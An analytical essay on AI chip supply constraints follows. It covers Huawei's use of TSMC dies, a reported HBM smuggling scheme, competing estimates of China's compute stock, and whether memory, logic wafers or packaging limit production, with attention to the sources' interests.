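A teardown can show who made a chip's parts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights announced in October 2025 that it had taken apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. The chips also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of HBM. Notebookcheck reports TSMC's response that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that production and sales of such chips had since stopped. TSMC had an interest in saying so, but its account fits the other evidence that Huawei was using up a stockpile.

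McGuire suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C, partly because Huawei's next chip is slower at arithmetic than the 910C. But Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. A few teardowns can't show how many dies SMIC made. Even if a laboratory opened five randomly chosen chips and found TSMC dies in all of them, SMIC could still have supplied up to 45 percent of the chips, because at that share the chance of picking none of SMIC's would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. Real samples aren't random either, since laboratories take what they can buy.

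Estimates of the TSMC stockpile also differ. TrendForce reports that CSIS's sources put it at just over 2 million dies. If that is right, SMIC would have had to supply up to about 450,000 of the 2.5 million dies that Huawei needed in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 180,000 910Cs, close to the official figure of 200,000, though the match may be a coincidence.

### Looking for smuggled memory in company accounts

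The American controls of December 2024 restrict HBM sold on its own, but a chip that contains HBM can still go to China if its performance is low enough. SemiWiki quotes SemiAnalysis's account of how two Taiwanese companies allegedly exploited this:

1. CoAsia, the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, sold HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company.
2. Faraday had another company package the memory next to a cheap logic die.
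3. Faraday shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks the packages used weak solder to make this easy.

Both companies publish their revenue every month, and a surge at CoAsia could mean that more Samsung memory is reaching the region. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled HBM rely on such surges.

The method has weaknesses besides the uncertain price of smuggled memory. If CoAsia sells memory to Faraday and Faraday resells it, both companies record revenue from the same memory, so adding their revenues would count it twice. Faraday's revenue also includes payment for the logic dies and packaging, so only part of it is for memory.

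Rising memory prices can also look like smuggling. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) found that world memory exports reached a record value in April 2026, though their volume was about the same as a year earlier. Suppose a distributor normally sells $100 million of memory, and its revenue doubles only because prices double. At the $15 a gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes, the extra $100 million would look like 6.7 million gigabytes of smuggled HBM, enough for about 56,000 Ascend 950DTs.

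Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed the scheme, and that they believed the trade had stopped. But Epoch AI infers from the same companies' revenue that smuggled memory could support 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026. The trade may have resumed, but higher prices for legal memory could explain at least part of the increase in revenue.

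### Two estimates of China's stock of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part article in an American newsletter, estimates the computing power available to Chinese companies. The first part adds up the supply of chips:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
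| Designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

More than a third of the total is in data centres outside China. The stock in China is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which is the better figure for an inspector or for anyone comparing the stock with production.

The range for the total seems to come from adding the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four components were low or all four were high. If the errors were independent, the 90 percent range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But a single news story can change the estimates considerably. Reports of an alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

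The second part starts from how much computing China's AI companies need. ChinaTalk calculates it in these steps:

1. Running AI models for users and businesses keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
2. If these chips are busy 55 percent of the time, the country needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. At 2,336 hours per chip, it needs another 128,000.
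4. Together that is about 558,000. If only 20 percent of the country's chips are in use, the total stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million.

The authors worked separately and compared results only at the end, but their agreement is still weak evidence because the answer depends so heavily on the 20 percent figure. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. A percentage picked at random from that range would give a total within 10 percent of 2.8 million about one time in five.

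The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle 45 percent of the time, and training chips that sit unused for most of the year. About 271,000 chips are busy at an average moment, and dividing that by 0.2 gives only 1.4 million.

Other evidence on the stock inside China fits the supply estimate better. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. However, this is only partly independent evidence, since ChinaTalk took its counts of Huawei and Nvidia chips from Epoch AI. A reader of the first article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing power as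 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit.

The figure of 2.8 million has since been presented with more certainty than it was originally. The first part says its author would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. A later ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, says that the two methods converged on 2.5 to 2.8 million.

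### Testing for a memory shortage in China

Unlike stock and sales totals, the four tests from growth diagnostics might show which input is scarce. They check for a high price, output that moves with the input's supply, costly workarounds, and better results among those who need the input least.

Prices seem to point to memory, since Chinese buyers pay several times the outside price for HBM on the grey market. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the shortage was also raising the price of finished AI cards. The Standard, which carried the story, gives these figures:

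| Card | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | About 170,000–210,000 in July | Above 250,000 | 20–50% |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 in January | Above 110,000 | About 22% |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 in January | Above 80,000 | About 30% |

Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent over the same two months that the 950DT's price rose, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases.

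A shortage of HBM doesn't easily explain why the 950PR's price rose by more than the 910C's, because the 950PR probably doesn't contain true HBM. Memory could still be the cause, since ordinary memory had also become expensive and customers who couldn't get a 950DT may have bought the slower 950PR instead. But a shortage of SMIC's logic dies would also raise the price of every card, so we can't tell the two causes apart from the price increases alone.

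The price difference between the two versions of the 950 is more informative. They have the same compute die, but the 950DT costs at least three times as much. If dies were the scarce part, the two prices should be much closer. Most of the extra 170,000 yuan is probably for faster memory, though other components may differ, and the 950DT price was a quote for a card Huawei had not yet released. The 910C also weakens the comparison, because it has HBM and more logic silicon than either version of the 950 but costs less than half as much as a 950DT. Buyers must therefore be paying for other features of the newer chip as well.

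The evidence on whether output follows the supply of memory is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Huawei chips with HBM falls slightly, from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third. In these estimates, more logic without more memory doesn't lead to more chips, which is what a memory constraint would cause. But Epoch AI calculated the 2026 figure from the supply of memory, so that figure can't confirm that memory is the limit. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 if it had had enough HBM. That estimate also comes from a model, and it is hard to reconcile with their estimate that SMIC alone would make enough dies for almost 1.5 million.

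Workarounds are better evidence because they cost money. Removing HBM from dummy chips is an expensive way to buy memory, and Huawei accepted much slower memory in the 950PR to avoid HBM. Beijing also requested relief on HBM but not on lithography, which suggests that HBM is the limiting input.

But Huawei has worked hard to get around a shortage of logic dies too. It obtained dies from TSMC through a shell company. Patel and colleagues believe it also had TSMC make its network switches and server processors, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. And the 950 has about 40 percent less logic silicon than the 910C, which suggests that good dies are scarce or expensive.

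Timing explains part of this. Huawei acquired the TSMC dies in 2023 and 2024, when SMIC was still struggling to increase production, and most of the memory workarounds came after the controls on HBM. The smaller dies probably have more to do with SMIC's poor yields on large ones. Logic can be expensive without being the input that limits production. Huawei may also be preparing for a time when memory is easier to get.

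Phone processors help test whether memory or logic wafers limit Huawei's AI chip output. They need SMIC's advanced wafers but no HBM, while most AI chips need both. Huawei still sells tens of millions of phones a year, which would be surprising if those wafers were extremely scarce. Among AI chips, the 950PR needs the least HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that it makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026. Both observations favour the memory explanation. However, phone processors are much smaller than AI dies and have better yields, so SMIC might prefer to make them even during a logic shortage.

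### A moving shortage in the American-led supply chain

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. CNAS reports that the tightest constraint on their expansion was advanced packaging in 2023 and power for data centres in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the constraint was the chips themselves, with both logic wafers and memory in short supply. Patel gives almost the same sequence and a plausible reason for it. Companies can expand packaging and power fairly quickly, and Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, but a fab takes two to three years to build. Fab capacity therefore became the limit as companies eased the other shortages.

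Factory data support the most recent change. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and close to 100 percent by the end of the year, according to CNAS. The early-2025 figure is weak evidence about AI chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that nearly all the main AI chip families move to 3 nanometres in 2026. It estimates that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year and 86 percent in 2027.

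The price of logic wafers is a poor guide to their scarcity. Patel said in March 2026 that TSMC wasn't raising its prices, although it had far more orders than it could fill. The orders TSMC refuses are better evidence of the shortage. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. Patel said that when Google asked for more, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps provide another 5 to 10 percent in 2026.

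Memory makers, by contrast, raised their prices sharply, by more than 600 percent for some types of DRAM in 2025. Export volumes barely increased, according to SemiAnalysis' data. Higher prices normally encourage producers to sell more, so the small increase suggests that the fabs had almost no spare capacity.

HBM prices rose less because buyers had fixed many of them in contracts. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM had become at least as profitable as HBM, which gave memory makers little reason to convert more wafers to HBM. The contract price therefore understates what an extra stack would be worth to a chip designer. SK Hynix has since sold out its HBM through 2029, according to a November 2026 news roundup listed on TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*.

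Rental prices show that computing power is scarce but not why. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. He expected its rental price to fall to around $1 an hour in 2026 if newer chips were plentiful, but some AI companies signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. CNAS cites an index of rental prices for the newer B200 that rose by about 15 percent between January and March 2026. A lack of powered data centres would raise rental prices just as a lack of chips would, because customers rent the chip and its place in a data centre together.

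Logic and memory supplies are probably both close to limiting production. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones to AI would be enough for another 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or about six per wafer. But they add that those chips would also need memory and packaging, and that designers would soon have to look for more HBM. In linear programming terms, the supply chain is near a kink, where one more unit of a single input adds little output.

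The phone market supports this view. CNAS reports that analysts expect the memory shortage to reduce smartphone sales by 13 percent and PC sales by 11 percent in 2026. If phone companies then cancel orders for processors, TSMC will have more 3-nanometre wafers for AI chips, so a memory shortage can ease a logic shortage.

Packaging is also still a constraint. Chiam and colleagues call it "tight but easing" and say that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make. But CNAS cites a report that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of packaging capacity. Companies that use the same factories can thus have different binding constraints, because each has reserved different amounts of wafers, memory and packaging. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern.

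### Interests behind the evidence

Most of the people who report these shortages have something to gain from them. Chip buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need, as American agencies did with copper in 1943. During the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough, and chipmakers expanded to meet demand that didn't exist. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for advanced wafers was about three times what the company could make, but some of that demand may have come from duplicate or precautionary orders.

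Executives also tend to name the shortage nearest to their own business. In January 2026 Wei said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers. In March a Broadcom executive agreed, but OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory, weeks after Sam Altman had said it was chips. These statements show that power was no longer the main complaint. But few of these executives can see the whole supply chain, so we can't tell from their statements whether logic or memory was scarcer.

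SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of the shortages it describes. When an interviewer asked Patel how much data-centre capacity Google would have by the end of 2027, he replied, "Buy my data." A more serious problem is that many other analysts rely on the same data. CNAS took its utilisation figures from Chiam and colleagues, and Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese memory. An error by SemiAnalysis could therefore reappear in several studies that seem to confirm one another.

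Claims from organisations that want particular policies need similar caution. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, an argument that is much stronger if chips are scarce. It discloses that the study was supported by a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell to China, told the government that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia's estimate of Huawei's 2025 sales was only about a quarter above IDC's figure, but its conclusion was more distorted, because even a million Ascends would have been a small fraction of Nvidia's own output.

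TSMC's spending is better evidence of a shortage than Wei's statements about one, because spending is harder to exaggerate. Wei has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that building too much would be a disaster for TSMC, but the company is still investing a record amount in 2026.
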